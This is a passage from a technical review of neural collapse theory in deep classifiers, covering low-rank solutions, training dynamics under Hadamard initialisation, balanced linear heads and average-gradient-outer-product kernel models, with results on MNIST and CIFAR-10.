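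Garrod and colleagues solved this problem assuming that the features of each class coincide, the class means have equal length, and the score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Each class then corresponds to a point on a circle, and the scores are the inner products between these points. Moving the points closer to a single line reduces the product of singular values for a given radius, but it also reduces the smallest angle $\delta$ between neighbours. Keeping every gap at 1 then requires a squared radius of $1/(1-\cos\delta)$. This larger radius increases the product by more than moving the points reduces it, so the best arrangement is a regular polygon with $K$ corners.

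The theorem does not rule out a better solution that violates one of the conditions, and it gives no finite depth at which the polygon becomes optimal. Garrod and colleagues also trained models with $L=10$ for a range of class counts. Whenever a run ended at rank two, its class vectors were evenly spaced on a circle. To speed up convergence, these runs used weak weight decay of 0.001 for the first two thirds of training and none for the last third.

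Regular polygons also appear in networks that are too narrow for a simplex ETF. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* because language models and face-recognition systems often have far more classes than feature dimensions. They used one weight matrix, fixed all features and weight vectors to length 1, and divided the scores by a temperature. Lowering the temperature towards zero has the same effect as making the scores very large.

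In this limit, the optimal weight vectors form a softmax code. A softmax code places $K$ points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions so that the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region containing them) is as large as possible. In two dimensions the softmax code is a regular polygon, and for $K\le d+1$ it is a simplex ETF.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that when the number of classes $K$ is from $d+2$ to $2d$, the softmax codes are exactly the sets of $K$ unit vectors in which no two form an acute angle. The paired solution is an example with $K=2d$. With ten classes in seven dimensions, six classes can form a simplex ETF in five dimensions, while the other four form two opposite pairs in the remaining two. Garrod and Keating had found such mixtures in models trained with weight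 decay.

Depth can therefore give a wide network a shape that a shallow network has only when it has too few dimensions. Garrod and colleagues proved this link only in the infinite-depth limit, but they also have numerical evidence at $L=4$. When a wide model of that depth finished training at rank $r$, its scores had nearly the same normalised margin as those of a one-layer model with only $r$ units.

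In a polygon, unlike in a simplex ETF, some classes are closer together than others. In the free-features model, every order of the classes around the circle is equally good, but with real images some orders are better than others. Jiang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with two-dimensional features on cars, cats, dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up next to each other. When the researchers fixed the last layer so that cats and dogs were opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements.

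### Larger singular values grow faster

The margin describes where training ends up after a very long time. The scores eventually grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, so doubling them requires squaring the time. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, its normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. The early phase of training may therefore determine the network's shape when training stops.

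Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, introduced special starting weights that make this phase tractable. They are called the Hadamard initialisation, and they require the number of classes to be a power of two. For four classes with one example each, the score matrix then has the pattern

$$\begin{pmatrix}p&q&r&s\\q&p&s&r\\r&s&p&q\\s&r&q&p\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column contains the same four numbers in a different order, so the probabilities that cross-entropy computes from the scores have the same pattern. All matrices with this pattern share the same singular vectors, so the singular vectors stay fixed during training.

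Only $K-1$ singular values, $a_1,\dots,a_{K-1}$, then change. They are all equal for a simplex ETF. With four classes, two equal values and a zero give the paired solution. If the layers start out balanced, then early in training, in suitably rescaled units,

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\approx a_i^{2L/(L+1)}(1-a_i).$$

Dividing by $a_i$ gives the growth rate relative to the current size, $a_i^{(L-1)/(L+1)}(1-a_i)$. For $L=1$ this is $1-a_i$, so smaller singular values catch up. The 2025 paper proved that with one weight matrix, training from such a start leads to neural collapse if all $K-1$ singular values are positive.

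For $L>1$, larger singular values grow faster relative to their size than smaller ones. At $L=3$ the relative growth rate is close to $\sqrt{a_i}$ while the values are small, so a singular value four times as large as another has twice the relative growth rate. The gradient for each matrix contains the product of all the others, so a direction that is already strong in those matrices gets a larger update. Garrod and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

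The same framework shows when a simplex ETF becomes stable, in the sense that small differences between the singular values shrink. In the rescaled units, this happens only once

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}a_i>\frac{(L-1)(K-1)}{L+1}.$$

For $L=1$ the threshold is zero, so the simplex ETF is always stable. For deeper models, in terms of scores, stability requires a gap of more than $K(L-1)/(L+1)$ between the correct class and the others. With 16 classes, the gap has to exceed 5.3 for $L=2$ and 10.7 for $L=5$. At a gap of 5.3, the network already gives the correct class a probability of about 93%. The unstable phase can therefore last until the network is quite confident on its training data.

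For $L>1$, the paired solution also becomes stable once the scores are large enough. Some starting points lead to it with certainty. Suppose the singular values alternate between a larger value $\gamma$ and a smaller value $\delta$. If

$$\frac{\gamma}{\delta}>\left(\frac{K}{K-2}\right)^{(L+1)/(L-1)},$$

the ratio keeps growing and the network approaches the paired solution. With 16 classes, a ratio of 1.5 is enough for $L=2$, and a ratio of 1.23 is enough for $L=5$. Deeper models therefore need less initial inequality to miss collapse.

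In simulations with 16 classes, the average effective rank after long training was 15 at $L=1$ and fell towards 4 in deep models. Four is the lowest rank the Hadamard pattern allows for 16 classes, so these runs could not reach the polygon. Larger starting values led to a higher final rank at $L=3$, because the network spent less time in the early phase.

Because of the special starting weights, the stability results only consider changes in the singular values. The instability results apply to the full model, because one path leading away from a simplex ETF is enough to show instability. When Garrod and colleagues trained a ten-class model from small random weights, the singular vectors moved at first, but the singular values then followed much the same course as under the Hadamard initialisation.

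### Why wide networks start closer to collapse

Large width works against this effect. Suppose that all weights and free features start as independent random numbers with variance $\epsilon^2/d$, where $d$ is the layer width. Garrod and colleagues proved that as $\epsilon$ goes to zero and $d$ goes to infinity, the initial rate of change of the scores approaches

$$\epsilon^{2L}(L+1)\left(I_K-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

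for one example per class. The matrix in brackets is the simplex ETF.

This is because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. Products of wide random matrices therefore stretch all the relevant directions by almost the same factor. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of about $1/K$, so the first update moves the scores in the direction of the one-hot target minus $1/K$ in every position. The resulting vectors, one per class, form a simplex ETF.

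All $K-1$ singular values then begin to grow at nearly the same rate, so depth has little inequality to amplify. The scores may become large enough to make the simplex ETF stable before the inequality matters. This explains the effect of width better than Garrod and Keating's earlier count of solutions, because it describes what training does from typical starting weights. But it does not prove that wide networks end in collapse, because the theorem covers only the first instant of training and does not say how wide a network has to be.

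Simulations with ten classes and $L=3$ agree with the explanation. In wider models, the first update was closer to a simplex ETF, the scores were closer to one after their norm had grown tenfold, and the final effective rank was higher.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Garrod and colleagues then trained a 20-layer ResNet with a fully connected ReLU head on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without an explicit penalty. They used 5,000 images per class and trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 10,000 images to approximate gradient descent on the full dataset. The networks reached about 100% training accuracy early, so most of the training came after that.

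In one set of experiments, the head had between one and eight layers of 50 units each. With one layer, the effective rank of the average scores for the ten classes was about nine, as neural collapse predicts. The effective rank fell as the head became deeper, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In another set, the head had three layers of between 50 and 200 units each, and the effective rank generally increased with width. Each setting had five runs.

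Both trends match the linear model, although the theorems do not cover ReLU heads. These tests resemble the terminal phase that Papyan and colleagues described more closely than the earlier experiments with heavy weight decay did, because no penalty forces the rank down. However, they test the hidden layers less directly, because the scores can have a lower rank than the class means that enter the last weight matrix. A low effective rank therefore rules out a simplex ETF in the scores but does not show how the class means are arranged in each layer of the head.

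Among 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to have lower test accuracy. Garrod and colleagues had expected this, because low-rank solutions get their large margins from larger scores rather than from better angles between classes. They caution that the relation is not absolute, since a randomly initialised network can have a high effective rank and still generalise poorly. The networks also differed in depth and width, either of which could affect accuracy independently of rank.

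## Wide networks that end in linear layers

The theorems in the previous sections are tractable because they treat the features as free variables, but this leaves out the inputs and most of the network. Jacot and colleagues studied whole networks, with at least two linear layers at the end, trained on actual inputs with squared error and weight decay. For some of these networks, they proved that gradient descent brings the last-layer features of each class close to a single point. They also proved that the class means come closer to an orthogonal frame as the number of linear layers grows, under an extra condition that they could establish for global minima but not for the end point of gradient descent.

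As before, $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are the last $L$ weight matrices, without biases, and $H_l$ holds the features that enter $W_l$. All $L$ layers are now linear. The features $H_1$ are no longer free variables, because $p$ nonlinear layers compute them from the inputs. The scores are $PH_1$, where $P=W_L\cdots W_1$. Training should bring these scores close to the one-hot labels $Y$.

### Balanced layers

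Two consecutive weight matrices are balanced if

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top .$$

When $W_l$ and $W_{l+1}$ are balanced, their non-zero singular values are equal, and each output direction of $W_l$ is an input direction of $W_{l+1}$ with the same singular value. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that in the simplest case, a chain of diagonal matrices, balance means that all the matrices have the same diagonal entries, up to sign.

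Weight decay produces balance between linear layers. Let $G_l$ be the derivative of the squared error with respect to $W_l$. With no nonlinearity between the two layers, the chain rule gives $G_lW_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top G_{l+1}$. Gradient flow with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ changes $W_l$ at the rate $-G_l-\lambda W_l$. Write $D_l=W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$ for the imbalance. In its rate of change, all the terms with $G$ cancel, which leaves

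$$\frac{dD_l}{dt}=-2\lambda D_l .$$

The imbalance therefore shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, regardless of the data and the rest of the network. This is slow: with weight decay and learning rate both set to 0.001, gradient descent takes about 350,000 steps to halve the imbalance.

Without weight decay, the imbalance stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any two consecutive linear layers, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU separates the two matrices, they proved only that, for each hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. This balances the sizes of the weights but not their directions, so the argument below does not carry over to ReLU layers.

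### Why the features of a class coincide

A small training error does not by itself imply DNC1. If the last weight matrix has the single row $(1,0)$, the features $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ get the same score, so two examples of a class can fit the same label even though their features are far apart.

Balance rules this out. In the example, $W_L^\top W_L$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ has to be the same matrix. The second row of $W_{L-1}$ is therefore zero, and so is the second entry of every feature vector. In general, balance confines the last-layer features to directions that affect the scores, and a small error then fixes their position along those directions. If the fit and the balance are both exact, then

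$$H_L=W_L^+Y,$$

where $W_L^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_L$. All examples of a class have the same column in $Y$, so they have the same features.

In the approximate case, let $\epsilon_1$ bound the Frobenius norm of the error $PH_1-Y$, and let $\epsilon_2$ bound the largest singular value of every $D_l$. If the weights and features are also bounded, the trace ratio in the last layer is at most of order $(\epsilon_1+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$.

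### Why more linear layers bring the means closer to right angles

The labels $Y$ contain $K$ orthogonal vectors, one per class. By the formula above, the last-layer class means are the columns of $W_L^+$, so the matrix of class means has the same condition number as $W_L$. The class means form an orthogonal frame exactly when all $K$ singular values of $W_L$ are equal.

To find these singular values, start with $PP^\top=W_L\cdots W_2\,(W_1W_1^\top)\,W_2^\top\cdots W_L^\top$. Balance lets us replace $W_1W_1^\top$ with $W_2^\top W_2$, which turns the middle of the product into $(W_2W_2^\top)^2$. Replacing $W_2W_2^\top$ with $W_3^\top W_3$ gives $(W_3W_3^\top)^3$, and so on up to

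$$PP^\top=(W_LW_L^\top)^L .$$

Each singular value of $P$ is therefore the $L$-th power of a singular value of $W_L$, and

$$\kappa(W_L)=\kappa(P)^{1/L}.$$

The whole head may stretch some directions much more than others, but each layer contributes only an equal share of the difference. The next table shows this for a head with $\kappa(P)=10$. Its last column uses the fact that if $K$ vectors have condition number $\kappa$, the cosine between any two of them is at most $(\kappa^2-1)/(\kappa^2+1)$.

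| Linear layers | Condition number of the last-layer class means | Smallest possible angle between two class means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 35° |
| 3 | 2.15 | 50° |
| 5 | 1.58 | 64° |
| 10 | 1.26 | 77° |
| 20 | 1.12 | 83° |

As the condition number approaches 1, $W_L^+$ becomes proportional to $W_L^\top$. Each row of the last weight matrix then points along the mean of its class, which is DNC3 in the last layer.

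By the same calculation, the class means that enter $W_l$ have condition number $\kappa(P)^{(L-l+1)/L}$ for every $l \ge 2$. In the head with ten layers, this is 7.9 for the second layer, 3.2 for the sixth and 1.26 for the tenth. Halfway through a head, the condition number is about $\sqrt{\kappa(P)}$ however many layers there are. Adding linear layers therefore brings the means closer to an orthogonal frame only near the output, whereas DNC1 holds from the second linear layer on.

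All of this requires $\kappa(P)$ to stay bounded as the head gets deeper. If $\kappa(P)$ doubled with every added layer, $\kappa(W_L)$ would stay near 2.

### What training provably reaches

Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches a small error and near balance, and hence approximate DNC1, under these assumptions:

- **Width:** the first hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. For all of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 units.
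- **Shape:** from the second layer on, no layer is wider than the one before it.
- **Activation:** the slope of the activation function always lies between some $\gamma>0$ and 1 and changes smoothly, and the function never increases the size of a number. A smoothed leaky ReLU qualifies, but ReLU does not, because its slope is zero for negative inputs.
- **Starting weights:** the second layer starts small enough and the others large enough. Standard random starting weights also work if the first layer is wider than the number of examples by a large enough constant factor.

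Weight decay must be of order $\epsilon_1^2$ and the learning rate at most of order $\epsilon_2$. Training then has two phases. In the first, the weights stay near their starting values and the error falls exponentially. The wide first layer guarantees this, because near the starting point the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the error, so training cannot stall. In the second phase, weight decay slowly balances the linear layers while the error stays small. The first phase takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the second takes about $1/\lambda$ times as many.

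Only the first phase needs the four assumptions. Any other conditions under which gradient descent reaches a small error could replace them. Jacot and colleagues expect a similar result for ReLU networks.

The theorem does not bound $\kappa(P)$, so it does not give DNC2. Jacot and colleagues offer two ways to get such a bound.

**Global minima.** Suppose that the nonlinear layers could produce the labels on their own, with weights whose squares sum to $c$. The linear layers could then all be $K\times K$ identity matrices, which adds $K$ to the sum of squares for each layer. The total, $KL+c$, limits what a global minimum can spend on weights. By the earlier formula for products of matrices, a head whose product has singular values $s_1,\dots,s_K$ needs at least

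$$L\sum_k s_k^{2/L}\;\ge\;KL+2\sum_k\log s_k .$$

The term $KL$ is the same on both sides. What remains for uneven singular values is a budget that does not grow with $L$. The head cannot escape this limit by making all its singular values small, because the nonlinear layers would then need larger weights to produce larger features. With inputs $X$ and $n$ examples per class, the result is

$$\kappa(P)\le\left(\frac{\|X\|_{op}}{\sqrt n-\epsilon_1}\right)^{K}\exp\left(\frac{c-pK+pK\log K}{2}\right),$$

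where $\|X\|_{op}$ is the largest singular value of $X$.

This bound is enough for the limit of infinitely many linear layers but is very loose for real networks. For ten classes and five nonlinear layers, the bound is over $10^{14}$ even if the first factor is 1 and $c$ is zero. It would take more than 340 linear layers to guarantee a condition number of 1.1 in the last layer.

In the linear model with free features, where the penalty on the features is the same in all directions, the frame was exactly orthogonal at every depth. In a whole network, some classes may be easier for the nonlinear layers to separate than others, so the features that enter the head can be uneven, and it takes many linear layers to even them out.

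**Large learning rates.** Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only where the largest curvature of the loss is below about $2/\eta$. Jacot and colleagues showed that once the network nearly fits the labels, the curvature is at least proportional to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\kappa(W_L\cdots W_l)^2 .$$

The loss is therefore too sharply curved at very uneven heads for a large learning rate. With a learning rate of order $1/L$, at least one of the products that start in the first half of the head has a bounded condition number, which is enough to bring $\kappa(W_L)$ towards 1 as $L$ grows.

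The proof that training reaches balance needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth, but the stability argument is only useful at rates of order $1/L$, so the two cannot yet be combined. Jacot and colleagues hope that a finer analysis will reconcile the two. So far, they have proved approximate DNC1 for gradient descent, and DNC2 in the last layer only for global minima or for solutions that satisfy the stability condition.

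### Experiments with linear heads

The experiments used networks much narrower than the theorem requires, trained with squared error and ordinary weight decay. In one, Jacot and colleagues added six fully connected layers to a 20-layer ResNet, the first three with ReLU and the last three linear, and trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 epochs with weight decay of 0.001. The features collapsed within each class. The condition number of the uncentred class means fell with each linear layer, and their matrix of inner products came close to a multiple of the identity. A nine-layer perceptron ending in four linear layers gave the same results on MNIST.

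The weight decay was far weaker than the 0.08 with which Súkeník and colleagues obtained low-rank heads on CIFAR-10. Training also included no penalty on the features, whereas Dang and colleagues used one with their linear heads. These measurements are the best evidence so far that an ordinarily trained network can develop an approximate orthogonal frame, although few practical networks end in several linear layers.

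Jacot and colleagues then varied the number of linear layers from one to five in a perceptron on MNIST and from one to six after a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They averaged 50 runs at each depth, with weight decay between 0.001 and 0.004. As the exponents above predict, more linear layers brought the last-layer class means much closer to an orthogonal frame, while the means at the input of the head moved slightly away from one. The within-class spread did not depend strongly on the number of linear layers.

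The imbalance between linear layers fell exponentially, levelled off at a small value, and fell again after a cut in the learning rate. The imbalance between nonlinear layers levelled off at a much higher value. In another test with 4 to 12 nonlinear layers, deeper networks had better-balanced layers on average, and fewer of their features were negative before ReLU. But the last nonlinear layers always had many negative entries before ReLU.

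### Why the low-rank solutions are no contradiction

The low-rank solutions of Súkeník and colleagues also arise with squared error and weight decay, but they need a final ReLU to restore rank $K$. A linear head has no ReLU, so its layers cannot raise the rank back to $K$ once it has fallen.

The assumption about the output guarantees this. Jacot and colleagues require the error $\epsilon_1$ to be below $\sqrt n$, the smallest singular value of $Y$. A network that gave zero scores to one entire class and fit the others perfectly would have a squared error of $n$. When the error is below $\sqrt n$, the scores have rank $K$, and so does every matrix in the head. For global minima, the theorem also requires $\lambda\le\epsilon_1^2/(KL+c)$, so weight decay must be weaker for deeper heads and is never strong enough to remove a class.

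The nonlinear layers can have low rank, because the theorem for linear heads does not restrict the class means before the last ReLU, where Súkeník and colleagues found the lowest ranks. The strong effect of ReLU in the last nonlinear layers is consistent with low rank there but does not establish it, because Jacot and colleagues did not report ranks for those layers.

The choice of loss matters just as much. Garrod and Keating showed that with cross-entropy, low-rank solutions can reach a lower training objective than collapsed ones, even in linear layers. The proof by Jacot and colleagues would also fail at its first step, because a small cross-entropy does not imply that the scores are close to $Y$.

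### Within-class collapse without balance

Balance is sufficient for DNC1 but not necessary. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, studied a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first layer and a linear last layer. They used weight decay and an entropy penalty, which keeps the weights spread out and makes exact balance impossible at any stationary point. They proved that the last-layer features still nearly coincide within each class wherever both the loss and the gradient are small. The small gradient confines the features to directions that affect the scores, as balance does in the other proof. They also proved that gradient flow reaches such points and that, for some well-separated data, the error on new examples also becomes small. Their theorems do not cover the angles between class means.

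### From collapsed features to low-rank weights

Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, dropped the linear layers altogether. They considered a fully connected network with biases, a smooth loss and smooth activation functions. At any critical point of the loss with weight decay $\lambda$, they proved that

$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}\,Z\le K}\|W_l-Z\|_F\;\le\;\frac{C}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W),$$

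where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance of the features that enter $W_l$ or any earlier hidden layer after the first. (Their own version uses the best grouping into at most $K$ clusters, which can only tighten the bound.)

The proof starts from the formula for $W_l$ as a sum over examples, given in the section on trained classifiers. This sum has rank at most $K$ when the features of each class coincide. If they only nearly coincide, we can expand the sum around the class means. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the bound on the remaining error scales with the squared distances from the examples to their class means.

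At typical weight decay, the bound requires very tight collapse. With $\lambda=0.0005$ and $C=1$, the theorem places $W_l$ within a distance of 1 of a rank-$K$ matrix only if the average squared distance is below 0.0005. $C$ depends on how strongly the gradient curves as the features change. It varies with the trained network, and the theorem gives no general limit for it.

This theorem assumes DNC1, so it explains why collapse in one layer forces low rank in later weight matrices but not why the collapse occurs. It also implies nothing about the angles between class means. It is consistent with ten means that are 5 degrees apart, with ten perpendicular means, and with the graph solution for ten classes, whose middle layers have rank five.

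Zangrando and colleagues trained four-layer networks on ten artificial clusters and found that the weight matrices came closer to rank ten when the clusters were tighter or the weight decay was stronger.

A second theorem addresses whether DNC1 is optimal when networks must fit the labels perfectly and the sum of squared weights in all layers after the first is minimised. The first hidden layer needs one unit per training example, and the activation functions must be invertible, which excludes ReLU. Under two further constraints, every minimum has DNC1 in all intermediate layers. The first limits how much the singular values can change between a layer's features and the inputs to the next layer's activation function. The second requires the features to have rank at least $K$ before each activation function, which excludes by assumption the kind of low-rank solution that beats the orthogonal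 frame. The corresponding theorem for networks with skip connections, covered in a later section, needs neither constraint.

At the minimum within these constraints, each layer's features are a rotated and rescaled copy of the next layer's inputs to its activation function. Just before the last weight matrix, this makes the class means orthogonal, because inverting the activation function on one-hot labels only rescales them. One layer further back, the inverse is applied to vectors that are no longer one-hot, so the angles can change. In this theorem, DNC1 therefore holds throughout the network, but DNC2 is certain only just before the last weight matrix.

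If every layer has as many neurons as there are training examples, almost every network that fits the labels is connected to such a minimum by a path along which the loss never increases. The theorem does not show that gradient descent follows this path. Zangrando and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 200 MNIST images from 100 random starting points, with a weak extra penalty on the features and no penalty on the first layer's weights. In every run, the within-class variation in the intermediate layers went to zero and the ranks ended close to ten.

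## A kernel model built layer by layer that also collapses

Collapse can also arise without gradient descent. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) built a network one layer at a time, fitting a new predictor to the labels at every layer. On three image datasets, the features within each class moved closer together and the centred class means approached a simplex ETF. They propose that the matrix behind this collapse, the average gradient outer product, also explains much of DNC1 in ordinary networks. The evidence for this proposal is weaker and has little bearing on DNC2.

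### The average gradient outer product

The gradient of a function at a point, written $\nabla f(x)$, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each input. For a function with one output and $N$ training examples, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

$$Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

For a classifier with $K$ scores, $\nabla f(x)$ is a matrix with one column per score, and the formula stays the same.

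Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2$ and the two examples $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The gradient is $(2x_1,1)$, which gives $(2,1)$ at the first example and $(-2,1)$ at the second. Averaging the two outer products gives

$$Q=\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradient is $(0,1)$. Its first entry is zero because the first input's effects have opposite signs and cancel, whereas in the AGOP they add up. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the AGOP's top eigenvectors as the input directions that influence the output most.

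Multiplying the inputs by $Q^{1/2}$ stretches the directions that affect $f$ and shrinks the others. Here it doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If $f$ depends only on $x_1$, as in $f(x)=x_1$, then $Q^{1/2}$ sets the second coordinate to zero. It then maps both $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ to $(1,0)$, whereas in the previous section these features had the same score but lay far apart.

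### Building the layers

The predictor at each layer uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Most of the experiments use the Laplace kernel $k(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|/2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and about 0.49 for perpendicular inputs of length 1. The prediction for an input $z$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples,

$$f(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,k(x_i,z),$$

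and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights $a_i$ for which $f$ fits every training label exactly.

On its own, this method measures similarity in the same way whatever the labels are. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed a way to adapt it: fit the predictor, compute its AGOP, use that matrix to change how the kernel compares inputs, and repeat. The result is a recursive feature machine. The deep version stacks several layers, and Beaglehole and colleagues build each one in five steps:

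1. Scale every feature vector to length 1.
2. Fit a kernel predictor to the labels.
3. Compute the predictor's AGOP, $Q_l$, with respect to the features of this layer.
4. Multiply the features by $Q_l^{1/2}$.
5. Multiply the result by a random matrix $R_l$ and apply ReLU, which gives the features of the next layer.

The random matrix has 1,024 rows and never changes. Apart from the rescaling in the first step, the finished model is a ReLU network without biases whose weight matrices are $R_lQ_l^{1/2}$.

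No error signal travels from later layers back to earlier ones, so the model doesn't use backpropagation, the usual method of computing how each weight in a network affects the loss. But every layer receives the labels directly through its own predictor, while a hidden layer in an ordinary network receives them only through the layers above it.

### Collapse on three image datasets

Beaglehole and colleagues first ran the model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. At each layer, they subtracted the global mean from the features, scaled each resulting vector to length 1, and computed the inner product of every pair. By the nineteenth layer, the inner products were about 1 for images of the same class and about $-\tfrac19$ for images of different classes, as in a simplex ETF with ten corners.

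The next experiments used about 20 layers and 50,000 images each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. The trace ratio fell roughly exponentially with depth, similar to the constant-factor drop per layer in trained networks. The whole reduction came from the AGOP step, multiplying by $Q_l^{1/2}$, while the random ReLU step raised the ratio slightly. The AGOP step also accounted for most of the evening out of the spacing between class means. Collapse also occurred when a cosine replaced the ReLU.

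The effect of the random step follows from a formula. If two vectors of length 1 have inner product $r$, and $R$ is a wide random matrix with suitably scaled entries, then after ReLU their inner product is close to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\pi}+\frac r2+\frac r\pi\arcsin r ,$$

and their lengths stay close to 1. An inner product of 0.9 becomes 0.91, and an inner product of 0 becomes 0.32. Both pairs move closer together, but the distance shrinks by only 5% for the first pair and by 17% for the second. Suppose that every pair within a class has inner product 0.9 and every pair from different classes has inner product 0. With many examples per class, the random step then raises the trace ratio by about 38%. The AGOP has to more than undo this at every layer.

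Beaglehole and colleagues measure DNC2 on class means centred and scaled to length 1. The measure therefore cannot distinguish an orthogonal frame from a simplex ETF, and it does not capture differences in length.

### Why a nearly linear kernel collapses the features

With a linear predictor, the AGOP step produces collapse at once. Suppose $f(x)=Bx$ fits every label exactly. The gradient is the same everywhere, so $Q=B^\top B$. For two examples $x$ and $x'$ with labels $y$ and $y'$, the inner product after multiplying by $Q^{1/2}$ is

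$$x^\top Q\,x'=(Bx)\cdot(Bx')=y\cdot y' .$$

The inner products between features match those between labels. With one-hot labels, these are 1 within a class and 0 between classes, so DNC1 and DNC2 both hold after a single step.

The experiments used label vectors with $+1$ for the correct class and $-1$ for every other class. The vectors for two different classes differ in only two positions, so with ten classes their cosine is 0.6. A linear predictor without a bias would therefore place the class means about 53 degrees apart rather than 90. Centring turns both this arrangement and an orthogonal frame into a simplex ETF, so the measurements are compatible with either. The choice of label code alone can determine whether the uncentred means are orthogonal.

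For kernels that are not linear, Beaglehole and colleagues rely on an approximation that holds for many kinds of high-dimensional data. It treats the matrix of kernel values as the matrix of ordinary inner products plus a multiple $\lambda_k$ of the identity. The random ReLU map likewise adds a multiple $\lambda_\Phi$ of the identity to the inner products. Let $E_l$ be the distance between the features' inner products after the AGOP step of layer $l$ and those of the one-hot labels. If $\lambda_k$ is small enough compared with $\lambda_\Phi/n$, their theorem gives

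$$E_{l+1}\le(1-\epsilon)E_l+O\!\left(\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\lambda_\Phi^2}\right)$$

for some $\epsilon>0$, so the features approach an orthogonal frame exponentially, up to a small error. (One line of the proof uses $1+1/\lambda_\Phi$ where the paper's own lemma gives $1/(\lambda_\Phi+n)$. Correcting it changes the constant by which the model rescales its features, but the error still shrinks.)

The nonlinear map raises the trace ratio, but it also keeps the next fit stable. After the AGOP step, the features span at most $K$ dimensions, and the $\lambda_\Phi$ that the map adds makes their inner-product matrix invertible again.

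The theorem also requires at least as many feature dimensions as training examples, and inputs whose inner-product matrix is safely invertible. The large experiments had 50,000 images but only 1,024 random features. The kernel was also not close to linear. The theorem requires $\lambda_k$ to be far smaller than $\lambda_\Phi$, each measured relative to the linear part of its kernel or map. For nearly perpendicular inputs of length 1, the same approximation gives a $\lambda_k$ of about 1.9 for the Laplace kernel and a $\lambda_\Phi$ of about 0.36 for the random map. The theorem gives a plausible mechanism for collapse, but it does not predict the collapse in the experiments.

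The theorem also places no condition on how the labels relate to the inputs. It would still predict collapse if someone shuffled the labels of the training images, making the classes meaningless. Collapse in this model is therefore not evidence that the features would help classify new images.

A second theorem identifies the kernel matrix that would best fit the labels in kernel ridge regression if the matrix could be chosen freely. This form of regression penalises the predictor's complexity with strength $\mu$. Every example has similarity 1 to itself, so the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix must add up to $Kn$. An eigenvalue $s$ contributes to the fit in proportion to $s/(s+\mu)$, and the labels occupy only $K$ directions. The best matrix has an eigenvalue of $n$ in each of these directions and zero in the rest, which makes the similarity 1 within a class and 0 between classes. With two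 classes, two examples each and $\mu=1$, the quantity to maximise is 2.67 for this matrix, compared with 2 when different examples all have similarity 0.

A freely chosen kernel matrix does not depend on the images, much like the features in the unconstrained features model. With distance-based kernels, a similarity near zero means only that two classes are far apart, so the result favours DNC1 but does not determine the angles between class means.

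### Weight matrix or ReLU?

Beaglehole and colleagues split each layer into parts to see whether ordinary networks collapse in a similar way. Any weight matrix factors as $W=USV^\top$, where $V^\top$ picks out perpendicular input directions, $S$ scales each of them, and $U$ rotates the result. Rotation preserves distances, so $U$ doesn't change the trace ratio, and any reduction within a layer must come from $SV^\top$ or from ReLU.

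They trained perceptrons with five hidden layers of 512 units, and also an 18-layer ResNet and a VGG11 network with five-layer heads. None of the fully connected layers had biases, and they trained with squared error on the same three datasets. In all three designs, $SV^\top$ could account for most of the reduction in the trace ratio, while ReLU often changed it little. The weight matrices shrink the directions in which images of the same class differ.

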